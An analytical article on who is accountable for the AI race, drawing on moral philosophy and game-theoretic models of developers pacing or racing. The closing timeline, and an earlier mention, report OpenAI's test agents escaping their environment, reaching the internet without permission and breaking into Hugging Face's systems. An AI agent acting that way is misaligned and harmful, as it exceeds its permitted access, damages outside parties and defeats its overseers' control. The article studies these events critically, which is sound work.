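# Who is in charge of the AI race? Accountability and the missing decision-maker

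## What it means for someone to be in charge

The AI race is the competition among a handful of companies, and between the United States and China, to build more capable artificial intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time. Each has a chief executive and a board who decide what it builds, but nobody has that authority over the race as a whole. This became a public issue in 2026, because people inside the companies began to say openly that the race was moving too fast to be safe and that none of them could slow it alone.

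In early September, appeals to slow the AI race came almost daily. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to continue at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. (Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend.) The same day, a second OpenAI post put the company's use of AI agents at 3.1 days of machine work for each day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in protest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling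 the pace unsafe, which *AI leaders call for a slowdown* (Foster, 2026) discusses. All these people wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to restrain a race that they or their employers were running. The leaders among them were still asking in December, when Dobie (2026) wrote a newspaper column about their plea, *AI race needs human judgment and restraint*.

In *No One Is Flying the Plane*, the novelist Will Self (2026) responds to a *Wall Street Journal* column in which Peggy Noonan called for a pause and described how OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and into another company's network. Noonan's account reminded Self of how Americans spoke of al-Qaeda after September 11, 2001. He thought that in both cases people saw a terrible effect and looked for an equally powerful mind behind it. This is a fair warning against looking for a single culprit behind the AI race. But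 a plane has a cockpit from which anyone who reaches it can fly, and it is much less clear whether the AI race has anything similar.

### Causing, controlling and answering for an outcome

Discussions of who is in charge tend to conflate three relations between a person and an outcome. A person *causes* an outcome, or helps cause it, if her acts contribute to it. She *controls* it if her decision alone can determine whether it happens. She is *accountable* for it if she is obliged to explain and justify her decisions to someone who can judge them and impose consequences.

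Contributing to a harm, being responsible for it and being accountable for it are different things. The political theorist Dennis Thompson uses the example of an oil spill in *Designing Responsibility* (2017). Workers on the rig may have contributed more to the spill than a distant executive did, but the executive's failure may still count as one of its most important causes if it was a neglect of duty. Neither the workers nor the executive have to account for anything unless a court, a regulator or a board can demand an explanation and act on it. Someone can also have a great deal of control without being accountable to anyone, as a dictator does. A minister, on the other hand, may have to answer for a blunder that she could not have prevented.

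The outcome that matters in the AI race is its *trajectory*: how fast capabilities grow, which of them come first, and under what safeguards. Many people help to cause it, including researchers, chip makers, investors and paying customers, but helping to cause it is different from controlling it. In a post that Fortune (2026) quoted, OpenAI stressed that people there still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". That may well be true, but it covers only OpenAI's systems. If the company paused with three rivals a few months behind it, the next advance would arrive a few months late, from a different company and under that company's safeguards. Even with complete control of their own model, the people who paused would have had hardly any control over the trajectory.

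### Two payoff tables

A small table with invented numbers can illustrate one reason companies that fear a race keep running it. Companies A and B each choose between *racing* and *pacing*. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means limiting speed so that safety work can keep up, without a general halt. A higher number is better for the company, counting both its profits and its share of any disaster.

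| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. A therefore gets one more point by racing, whatever B does. B faces the same numbers, so both race and end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. This is a *collective-action problem*: each party's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off than joint restraint would. Game theorists call the two-player version the prisoner's dilemma. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, proves that this problem arises in a single round of play whenever each player does better by racing, whatever the others do, and everyone would prefer universal restraint to universal racing. Under those conditions, universal racing is the only outcome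 in which no player would want to change its choice alone.

Better information alone does not help, because even if inspectors proved to A that B was pacing, A would do best to race and collect the 4. A penalty would change the choice. If an authority fined every racing company 2 points, racing would bring 2 against a pacing rival and −1 against a racing one, in both cases less than pacing brings. Any fine above 1 would be enough if the authority caught every offender, but if it caught only half of them, the fine would have to exceed 2. Enforcement therefore also needs inspection, to catch offenders.

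Now suppose that a company that races ahead of a pacing rival gets 2 instead of 4, with the other payoffs unchanged, perhaps because its managers now think a hurried win is more dangerous than a safe tie.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| A races | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B paces, A now does best to pace as well. If B races, A still does best to race. Both companies pacing is stable, and so is both racing, and which of the two comes about depends on what each expects of the other. This is an *assurance problem*: each party would hold back if it were sure that the others would. (The textbook version, the stag hunt, has two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either could catch a hare alone.)

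In this second game, A's better choice depends on how much it trusts B. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B pacing. On average, pacing gives A 3*p* and racing gives it 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so pacing is better when *p* is above one half. An inspector's report or a record of kept promises could raise *p* above that level without any fine. In the first game, pacing gives 3*p* and racing gives 1 + 3*p*, so racing is better by one point however much A trusts B.

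Public statements are poor evidence of which table fits AI, because the tables differ only in what a company or country would do if it knew that everyone else was holding back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* chose the first table because everyone may be safer slowing down together, while any company or country that slows alone risks defeat. That description fits both tables equally well, since pacing together brings 3 and pacing alone brings 0 in each. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued against pausing: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His reason also fits both tables, because racing is the best reply in either game to a rival who is certain to race. Dasdan leans towards the harsher reading for AI, but only if the payoffs really have that shape.

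The players may also have different payoffs. If A has the payoffs in the first table and B has those in the second, A races whatever B does, and B sees this and races too. With more players, one who races regardless is enough to spoil an assurance of restraint that all the others would have honoured.

Real races have more than two competitors, which usually makes matters worse. Dasdan cites the economist Thomas Schelling's result that, when the private gain from breaking ranks and the total harm are both fixed, adding players shrinks each one's share of the harm but not the gain. Repeating the game makes restraint more attractive. If the first game recurs indefinitely and each company responds to a breach by racing forever after, a breach gains 1 point immediately and loses 2 in every later round. Pacing is then the better choice for any company that values each round at least a third as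 much as the one before it, provided that rivals notice breaches promptly. This works only if there are later rounds. *Recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, worries people partly because a company that achieved it first might never have to face its rivals on equal terms again.

These tables show only the companies' payoffs, not the public's. Two companies could therefore reach the outcome worth 3 to each of them on terms that suited nobody else.

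### Risk that lies in the situation

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, called risks of this sort *structural*, because they arise from the incentives and surroundings in which people build and use the technology. They observed that policy discussion sorted the dangers of AI into two categories: misuse, where a person does harm with it, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both direct attention to the last link in a causal chain, and to one agent who should have behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk as a third category, and their test for it is whether changing one agent's behaviour would reduce the danger. Often it would barely do so. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had grown so steep than what set it off.

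Their best example is a 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber car hit and killed someone. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. More skilled engineers might have helped a little, but they would have faced the same pressure.

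Within a country, legislatures and courts can change such pressures by making rules that bind every competitor and imposing fines like the one in the first table. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that no overarching authority exists to do this between countries, and that a shared norm would need an agreed definition of the problem, agreed limits, the technical means to monitor them and the political means to punish violators.

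None of this absolves the individuals, since somebody at Uber did turn off the brake. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) treat races and coordination failures as amplifiers of every other kind of AI risk. That seems more accurate than putting harms that are nobody's fault in a separate category. They also warn that when harm emerges from many actors at once, responsibility becomes so diffuse that the usual ways of holding people to account no longer work.

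### Many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the *problem of many hands*, in which so many officials contribute in so many ways to what a modern state does that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the result. Blaming whoever is at the top may punish someone who could not have prevented the harm, and blaming the whole organisation treats the reckless and the careful alike.

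Thompson holds individuals responsible more readily than is customary, and rejects defences that would excuse too much. One is common among people in a race, who say, "If I don't do it, someone else will." If that excuses the first person, it also excuses every possible replacement, and nobody is responsible for an act that somebody performed. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it had nobody else been ready to do it. Another excuse is "I had no choice", which usually means that the speaker disliked the available choices. Thompson allows that regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but says they could have insisted on safety spending to match the risk. Describing the outcome narrowly also makes it easier to assign responsibility. Particular people can answer for releasing a model without a certain test, even though hardly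 anyone can answer for the speed of AI progress.

Even so, Thompson concedes that all the individual faults behind a great disaster, taken together, still look small beside the damage. His remedy is to name overseers in advance to watch how an organisation works and correct it, so that next time it is clear whom to blame. They must be independent enough to resist pressure, but they must also know the organisation well. These requirements conflict because the best knowledge of an organisation comes from friends inside it.

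Inquiries tend not to name the people at fault. The commission on the September 11 attacks declined to judge individuals, and one of its co-chairs later said a list of culprits would have "blown the commission apart".

### Responsibility for failing to organise

Someone has to appoint Thompson's overseers, but rivals in a race have no common superior. The philosopher Virginia Held had already asked, in a 1970 paper, whether people with no organisation can be at fault for not creating one. Philosophers still argue over the example of a subway car in which a few strangers watch a man beat another passenger. *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* (Schmid, 2016) discusses a version in which the attacker is too strong for any one of them and two acting together could stop him, but no one moves.

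For Held, being responsible for an act requires, among other things, being aware of its moral nature. Strangers who witness an attack in a subway car can meet that condition, since they can all see what is happening and that it ought to stop. None of them could subdue the attacker alone, so it would be unfair to blame any one of them for not doing so. But they could have formed a group able to act, and Held holds them responsible for failing to. That responsibility falls on every member, though perhaps in very different proportions. If Held is right, the lack of anyone in charge is a poor defence for people who could have appointed someone.

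Schmid argues that a group can fail without every member sharing the blame. A passenger might call the police and ask the other passengers for help, only for them all to look away. The group has still failed, and she is part of it, because what it failed to do was act together with her. Yet she has done nothing wrong. Schmid concludes that the failure belongs to the passengers together, but the blame for it passes to those who refused to help.

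The objection seems sound, but most of Held's point still holds. The objection also suggests how to judge a developer that calls for restraint. The passenger in Schmid's example did everything she safely could, and she was not taking part in the beating. A company that asks for an industry-wide slowdown while building as fast as it can is in a weaker position. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, made this kind of charge against OpenAI, citing its efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require.

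Whether a group is to blame also depends on why it failed to act. *Collective Omissions and Responsibility* (Petersson 2007) imagines a victim under a girder that two people could lift together. If the two had no way to communicate, neither is to blame. If one refused even to consider what they could do jointly, that person is at fault. If both wanted to help but argued over whether to pull on "three" or on "ten" until the victim died, they may be responsible as a pair. American developers can hardly claim that they had no way to communicate, since more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the same petition. The question is harder for Washington and Beijing. Petersson borrows a principle from the philosopher Donald Regan, that one may not simply take other people's behaviour as given. On that view, Bessent's remark about China would be an excuse only if someone had seriously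 tested whether it was true.

### Four questions

Some attempts to slow or steer AI involve a single company, and others would create a *steering body*, meaning any institution with authority to set or limit the pace and direction of AI development across developers. The same four questions apply to all these attempts.

1. Who could decide? Helping to cause the trajectory is not enough. The person or body must be able to settle something about it.
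2. Whom would the decision bind? A company that binds only itself may land in the cell worth 0, with its rival free to race.
3. What would the decider know? A limit on speed means little to someone who cannot tell how capable the newest models are or whether anyone is breaking the limit.
4. To whom would the decider answer? Someone outside must be able to demand reasons, judge them and impose consequences.

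A chief executive knows the model well and can decide within an hour to halt a training run, but that decision binds only one company, and the executive answers mainly to its board. A national legislature answers to voters and can bind every developer in its territory, but its authority ends at the border and it knows far less about the models.

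## When rival developers hold back: a formal model

The payoff tables gave each company a single choice between two speeds. Real developers can speed up, slow down or stop at any time, and they watch one another as they do. The danger they face also depends on how far safety work has come. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model these conditions with two firms that care only about profit, to find out when such firms would slow to a safe pace without a government making them. The result depends mainly on the size of the risk. When it is low, the firms race. When it is high, they can settle on holding back, and in between they may do either.

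### Two firms and a moving threshold

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past speeds, so a firm that races for a year gains one unit, and a firm at half speed gains half a unit in the same time.

A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or how well prepared institutions are, also rises at a fixed speed *g*, strictly between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The *hazard*, *h*, is the rate at which disaster then strikes if it has not struck already. At a hazard of 0.04 a year, the chance of disaster in a year spent above the threshold is just under 4 percent. If the leader pauses above the threshold, the danger continues until the threshold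 catches up.

In symbols, with *D* for the leader's distance above the threshold:

*D* = max(*A*₁, *A*₂) − *X*

hazard = 0 if *D* ≤ 0, and *h* if *D* > 0

profit of firm 1 = exp(*aA*₁ − *bA*₂)

The last line means that each small gain in a firm's own capability raises its profit in proportion to *a*, and each small gain in its rival's capability lowers that profit in proportion to *b*. Since *a* is larger than *b*, both firms earn more if they advance together. The examples that follow use the invented numbers in the right-hand column below.

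| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *A*₁, *A*₂ | Capability of firm 1 and of firm 2 | Equal at the start |
| *X* | Safety threshold | Level with both firms at the start |
| *g* | Speed at which the threshold rises | 0.5 |
| *h* | Hazard above the threshold, per year | Varies |
| *a* | Effect of a firm's own capability on its profit | 0.16 |
| *b* | Effect of the rival's capability on that profit | 0.10 |
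| *r* | Discount rate, at which firms mark down future profits | 0.10 |

Fudenberg and Koh also allow the hazard to grow as the leader gets further ahead of safety. They then use an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the growing hazard does.

### When pacing pays both firms more

Suppose both firms start level and exactly on the threshold, each earning a profit of 1 a year. If both pace, they move at speed *g* and stay on the threshold. After *t* years each has gained *gt* units of capability, so its profit has grown to exp(*g*(*a* − *b*)*t*). Nothing threatens that income, and the firms value a dollar *t* years from now at exp(−*rt*) today. Adding up all future years gives

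value of pacing = 1/(*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*)).

If both race, profits grow at the faster rate *a* − *b*. But the firms are above the threshold from the first instant, and they are still in business after *t* years only with probability exp(−*ht*). The sum is then

value of racing = 1/(*r* − *a* + *b* + *h*).

Both are the usual formula for a growing income, one divided by the discount rate less the growth rate, with the hazard added where the income may suddenly end. Pacing is worth more when its denominator is smaller, which happens when

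*h* > (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*).

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing. The discount rate has dropped out, so the firms' patience does not matter when the hazard is constant.

In the example, *a* − *b* is 0.06 and pacing is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.03), or 14.3 years of the firm's starting profit. Racing is worth 1/(0.04 + *h*), so both firms are indifferent when the hazard *h* is 0.03. They would rather race at a hazard of 0.01, where racing is worth 20 years of starting profit, and pace at 0.05, where racing is worth 11.1.

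### Where racing survives anyway

The firms may race even if both would be better off pacing. Whether they do depends on the game's *equilibria*, the pairs of strategies in which neither firm could gain by changing only its own. Fudenberg and Koh first look at strategies that respond only to the current capabilities and threshold, not to past conduct.

Suppose a firm's rival will race whatever the firm does. If the two are level, slowing down does not make the firm safer, because the rival carries on past the threshold without it. If the firm has a small lead, keeping to the threshold avoids all risk until the rival catches up. During that time, the firm's profit growth is lower by (1 − *g*)*a*, and the rival's progress hurts it as much as before. This slowdown is therefore worthwhile only if *h* exceeds (1 − *g*)*a*.

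That threshold is higher than (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), the hazard at which pacing together becomes worthwhile. A firm loses less when both slow down than when it slows down alone, because its rival's progress then does it less damage. Between the two thresholds, racing remains an equilibrium although both firms would prefer pacing together. In the example, the thresholds are 0.03 and 0.08.

| Hazard per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What can last |
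|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20.0 | 14.3 | Only racing |
| 0.04 | 12.5 | 14.3 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.09 | 7.7 | 14.3 | Only pacing |

The middle row is an assurance problem. The range of hazards that produces it is (1 − *g*)*b* wide, so firms are most likely to face it in markets where a rival's progress does them a lot of damage. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, a firm with a slight lead keeps to the threshold until its rival draws level. Against a rival that never slows down, this earns 0.3396 per unit of starting profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 from racing at once, and that difference is enough to rule out the slowdown.

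*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), quotes two chief executives whose remarks fit the middle row. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Unlike most public statements, these answers bear on which payoff table applies, though they committed neither man to anything.

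If Hassabis and Amodei meant what they said, inspection without fines might be enough, as in the second payoff table. In the top row, a steering body would have a much harder task, because it would have to hold both firms to a pace neither wanted.

Pacing also requires the leader to give up its lead for a shared and safer future. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races until it draws level, and a leader that holds back allows this. This works only if the follower then slows down too, which people who are behind may not be inclined to do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simulated race chose unsafe development more readily when they were behind, and that they also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round.

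If level firms are already above the threshold, they can pause until safety catches up, but while they wait they remain in danger and their profits don't grow. At a hazard of 0.04 in the example, pausing is worth more than racing only if the wait is no longer than about two years. Two years of racing from the threshold puts the firms far enough ahead that safety would need about that long to catch up. After that, even firms that would have paced from the start no longer have a reason to stop.

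If firms remember past conduct, they can sustain pacing here by threatening to race forever after a breach, as in the repeated payoff game. Fudenberg and Koh show that this works only if pacing is worth at least as much as racing to each firm, the same condition already derived.

### Faster safety research and hidden models

Faster safety progress favours pacing, because a firm that keeps to the threshold then gives up less growth. Both cutoffs are proportional to 1 − *g*, so they fall as *g* rises. In the example, with a hazard of 0.02, racing is the only equilibrium when *g* is 0.5. When *g* is 0.7, the cutoffs drop to 0.018 and 0.048, and pacing also becomes an equilibrium. When *g* is 0.9, they drop to 0.006 and 0.016, and racing is no longer an equilibrium.

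This result is weaker if the hazard starts at zero and grows steadily with the distance above the threshold. Rapid safety progress then keeps even a racing firm close to the threshold, where the danger is slight. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms may then still race however close *g* comes to 1. Patience also matters here, because a race becomes more dangerous the longer it goes on, and patient firms give more weight to later years.

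So far each firm could always see the other's capability. But companies build and use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, *L*, between developing a capability and deploying it. Only deployed models earn profits, create risk and become visible to the rival. A firm that secretly starts racing while the other paces builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before the other can respond. Once the rival notices and races too, both move at full speed, so the lead never closes.

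With a constant hazard, the value of cheating in this way works out as

(1 − exp(−*xL*))/*x* + exp(−*xL*)/*y*,

where *x* = *r* − *a* + *bg* + *h* and *y* = *r* − *a* + *b* + *h*. The first term is the profit earned while the rival is still pacing, and the second is the profit from the race that follows. At a hazard of 0.04, *x* is 0.03 and *y* is 0.08. Cheating is then worth less than pacing if the lag is under three years, and more if it is longer. At a hazard of 0.031, where pacing is only slightly better than racing, a lag of three and a half months is enough to make cheating pay. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can last whatever the lag.

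A long enough lag can therefore turn an assurance problem into a collective-action problem, in which trust no longer helps. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms may gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest an *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access to a developer, and name the testing organisation METR as a candidate. In terms of the four questions, such an evaluator has no power to make decisions or bind the firms, but it provides the information they need to hold each other to any commitment.

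### When knowing more makes things worse

An older, much-cited model suggests the opposite. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013; journal article 2016) found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another.

In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum *M*. Each team also chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster, which is worth 0 to everybody. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* measures *enmity*, or how much a team minds losing. When *M* is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

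Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *M*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway, it makes disaster more likely by the same tiny amount. The two effects balance when *se*/*M* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = *M*/(*en*), or full safety if that exceeds 1. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *M*/(*en*), or zero if the teams choose full safety. This chance rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them.

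With *M* = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When every team knows every team's capability, the best team sets its safety just low enough that the runner-up gains nothing by trying to catch up. That level is very low if the two are close in capability. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks and strong teams can be careful. Adding teams can then reduce the danger if skill matters enough, because the winner is less likely to be weak. Full information is safer than private information in some cases where enmity is low and skill brings little reward. In every case that Armstrong and colleagues plot, the safest of the three conditions is the one in which no team knows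 any team's capability, including its own.

The disagreement with *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* comes from what a team can do with its knowledge of its rivals. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their safety level once, so they can use the knowledge that a rival is close only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other repeatedly, so knowledge lets each firm hold back when its rival does. AI developers release models every few months and can change course each time, so repeated responses seem closer to the present race. A single choice would fit a final sprint in which whoever finishes first takes everything.

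More transparency is not always better, even with repeated responses. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops can never start again, and that the risk comes from building more advanced systems, not from having them. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows the other will see it and have no reason to continue alone. If firms find out very slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

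The results are more complicated when each firm suspects that the other might be the kind that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is moderate, faster detection can at first do harm, because each firm loses little by continuing until it sees the other stop, so neither wants to stop first. Stopping early becomes stable again only when detection is faster still. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore leave the firms worse off. This depends on stopping being irreversible, since a developer that could resume at once would risk much less by stopping first.

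### More than two developers

One firm's restraint usually achieves less when there are more developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models *N* labs that each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all, and a lab that reaches very advanced AI earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize.

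Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard before a lab will accept it. If one rule slowed all the labs together, the labs would lose only a month's discounting, so the answer is *r*. A single lab that slows down removes only its own share of the industry's hazard, one part in *N*, but bears the full cost of its delay. It also loses ground in the contest. Its hurdle is

*Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*w*,

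where *k* measures how much a month's lead improves the odds and *w* is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three labs and Gan's numbers this is about 8.3 percent a month, against 0.25 percent under a common rule. Nearly all of the difference comes from the contest.

In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule they would take 69 months, and the chance would be 6 percent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the contest to make the labs race at that speed, so these figures are not forecasts. The difference between racing and following a common rule is more informative than the figures for either case.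 With two racing labs instead of three, the chance of catastrophe falls to 53 percent, and with four or five it rises to 81 percent.

Gan is also less hopeful than Fudenberg and Koh about faster safety research. In Gan's model, making safety work a quarter more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept to their speed. Because they respond by racing harder, it falls only to 66 percent. Safety progress can move firms from racing to pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but Gan's labs are already in a race they will not leave, so they use part of the safety gain to go faster.

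Transparency helps in Gan's model if complete. If every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and the labs would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Real publication falls well short of that. It comes late, labs keep some of their work private, and foreign rivals can read it too.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of firms through a different mechanism. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people.) In its model, firms split limited resources between speed and safety. When the industry's resources are divided among more firms, they shift spending towards speed, and disaster becomes more likely. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though building AGI has a negative expected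 value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes that reasoning to the extreme case, in which a disaster would harm every player equally, whoever caused it. The harm then appears on both sides of the choice between waiting and going first, and cancels out, so the players race as if there were no risk, however terrible the disaster would be. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the size of the risk almost entirely determines the outcome. The models differ in whether holding back makes a firm itself safer. It does if the rival slows down in response, or if the firm has a lead and can stay below the threshold for a while, but not if someone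 else will soon take the same risk.

The effect of one developer slowing down depends heavily on how its rivals react. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm that convincingly commits to going slower can lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, the reaction depends on the number of labs and on how large the prize is relative to what each surviving lab would have without it. With two labs, the other always responds to a small slowdown by slowing a little itself. With three, the rivals slow only if the prize is more than three times that value, and with four, only if it is more than eight times. Otherwise they speed up. One lab's restraint is therefore least likely to spread when there are many labs, which is also when it is hardest to agree on a common rule.

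Polborn (2025), who later co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, had earlier concluded in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* that the danger is greatest with two rivals, rather than with many. In that model, the players choose how few restrictions to put on a technology, and only the least restricted version determines the risk. Whoever goes furthest therefore bears all the extra danger, however many rivals there are. But the reward for going further shrinks as the number of rivals grows, because a small advantage is less likely to decide a contest among many. This result holds when the players value winning less than survival, but not when the prize is big enough. In Gan's model, an extra frontier developer adds a separate source of danger, whereas in Polborn's it matters only if it is the most reckless. Which is more realistic depends partly on how AI disasters would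 come about.

Polborn also finds that all players in his model end up with equally loose restrictions, and that the one who cares most about winning determines how loose they can be. The more cautious players cannot hold that player back, and they lose ground if they keep stricter rules. In a sense the most reckless player decides for everyone, without authority over the others or any duty to explain the decision to them.

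### Countries, politics and people outside the race

The players in most of these models are firms. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Root (2026) makes those two countries the players in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) calculates how much time two such countries would need to respond to a breach. When they are equally capable, an agreement to slow down holds only if a country that broke it would need a lead of at least 6.89 months to gain a decisive advantage.

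Unlike firms, states can bomb a rival's data centre. In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) argues that the struggle to control AGI could cause a disaster before anyone has built it, since governments might attack a rival just because they believed it was close to building it. He compares this to passengers who crash a car by fighting over the steering wheel. His model covers any number of states and labs, which can share their findings or keep them secret. In the model, an inspector who examines a state or lab that is cheating catches it 80 percent of the time. He says cooperation can last if shared knowledge is valuable enough, inspection is cheap enough and punishment is severe enough.

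The danger he describes is plausible, but the theorem gives little reassurance about it. Young only sketches a proof. His conditions together also imply that a player gains more from shared knowledge than from cheating, even before counting any punishment. If that were true of AI, developers would have little conflict to resolve. Young acknowledges several other ways the scheme could fail. A lab might train a small system without inspectors noticing and scale it up later, new developers might enter, or the world might split into two rival blocs.

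All these models treat a company or a country as a single decision-maker with one set of payoffs, but the protests and resignations of 2026 suggest that neither is. A chief executive who wants to hold back has to convince a board and investors, and may lose the job to someone who would rather race. A government's promise may last only until the next election. Rivals must therefore guess who will be in charge later as well as what the present leaders intend.

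The models also mostly assume that everyone agrees on how dangerous the technology is. Suppose instead that one firm in the earlier example believes the hazard is 0.01 and the other believes it is 0.05. The first values racing at 20 and pacing at 14.3, so it races. The second values racing at only 11.1, but its rival will not slow down, and 0.05 is below the hazard of 0.08 at which slowing down alone would become the better choice. It races too. Both firms are rational and honest, yet the less worried firm's belief leads both to race. Its rival cannot distinguish it from the player in *Racing to Ruin* who never stops. A monitor that reported only capabilities would not reveal the difference, so the firms would need evidence about the risk itself.

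Finally, the players count only their own losses. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a disaster's only effect is to end the two firms' profits. At a hazard of 0.02, both firms in the example prefer racing, which is worth 16.7 to them against 14.3 for pacing, even though it carries an 18 percent chance of disaster within ten years. Even when pacing is stable, the firms may not choose it. Fudenberg and Koh show that if a firm's own progress is profitable enough, an equilibrium with risky development pays both firms more than pacing. The example meets this condition at a hazard of 0.04. Gan's common rule likewise maximises the labs' payoffs and leaves out losses to anyone else.

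At a hazard of only 0.01, racing brings each firm in the example 5.7 more years' worth of profit than pacing, or 11.4 for the two together. Suppose that outsiders discount the future as the firms do, and ignore whatever they gain from getting better AI sooner. By a rough calculation, pacing would then be better overall if a disaster cost outsiders more than about 126 times one firm's annual profit. A disaster bad enough to put two of the world's largest AI companies out of business could easily cost everyone else more than that.

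## OpenAI stops part of its own work after the Hugging Face break-in

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had left their test environment and broken into the systems of outside companies. One of those companies was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then paused part of its training while its rivals continued theirs.

The models in the previous section treat a developer as a single player. At OpenAI, several groups had a chance to stop the tests before the break-in, and they knew very different things. Most of the dates below come from two OpenAI statements, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026).

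| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Testing continued |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert | On-call staff let the evaluation run |
| July 4–8 | Agents' activity knocked out a shared service | Security staff rebuilt it, and evaluations resumed |
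| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody noticed |
| July 19–21 | A new alert led investigators to OpenAI's own agents | Staff began stopping the evaluations, and the company went public |
| August 7 | OpenAI found that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking ability | It slowed the release |
| August 18 | OpenAI described a two-week training pause | Its largest planned run stayed on hold |
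| September 3 | | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra |
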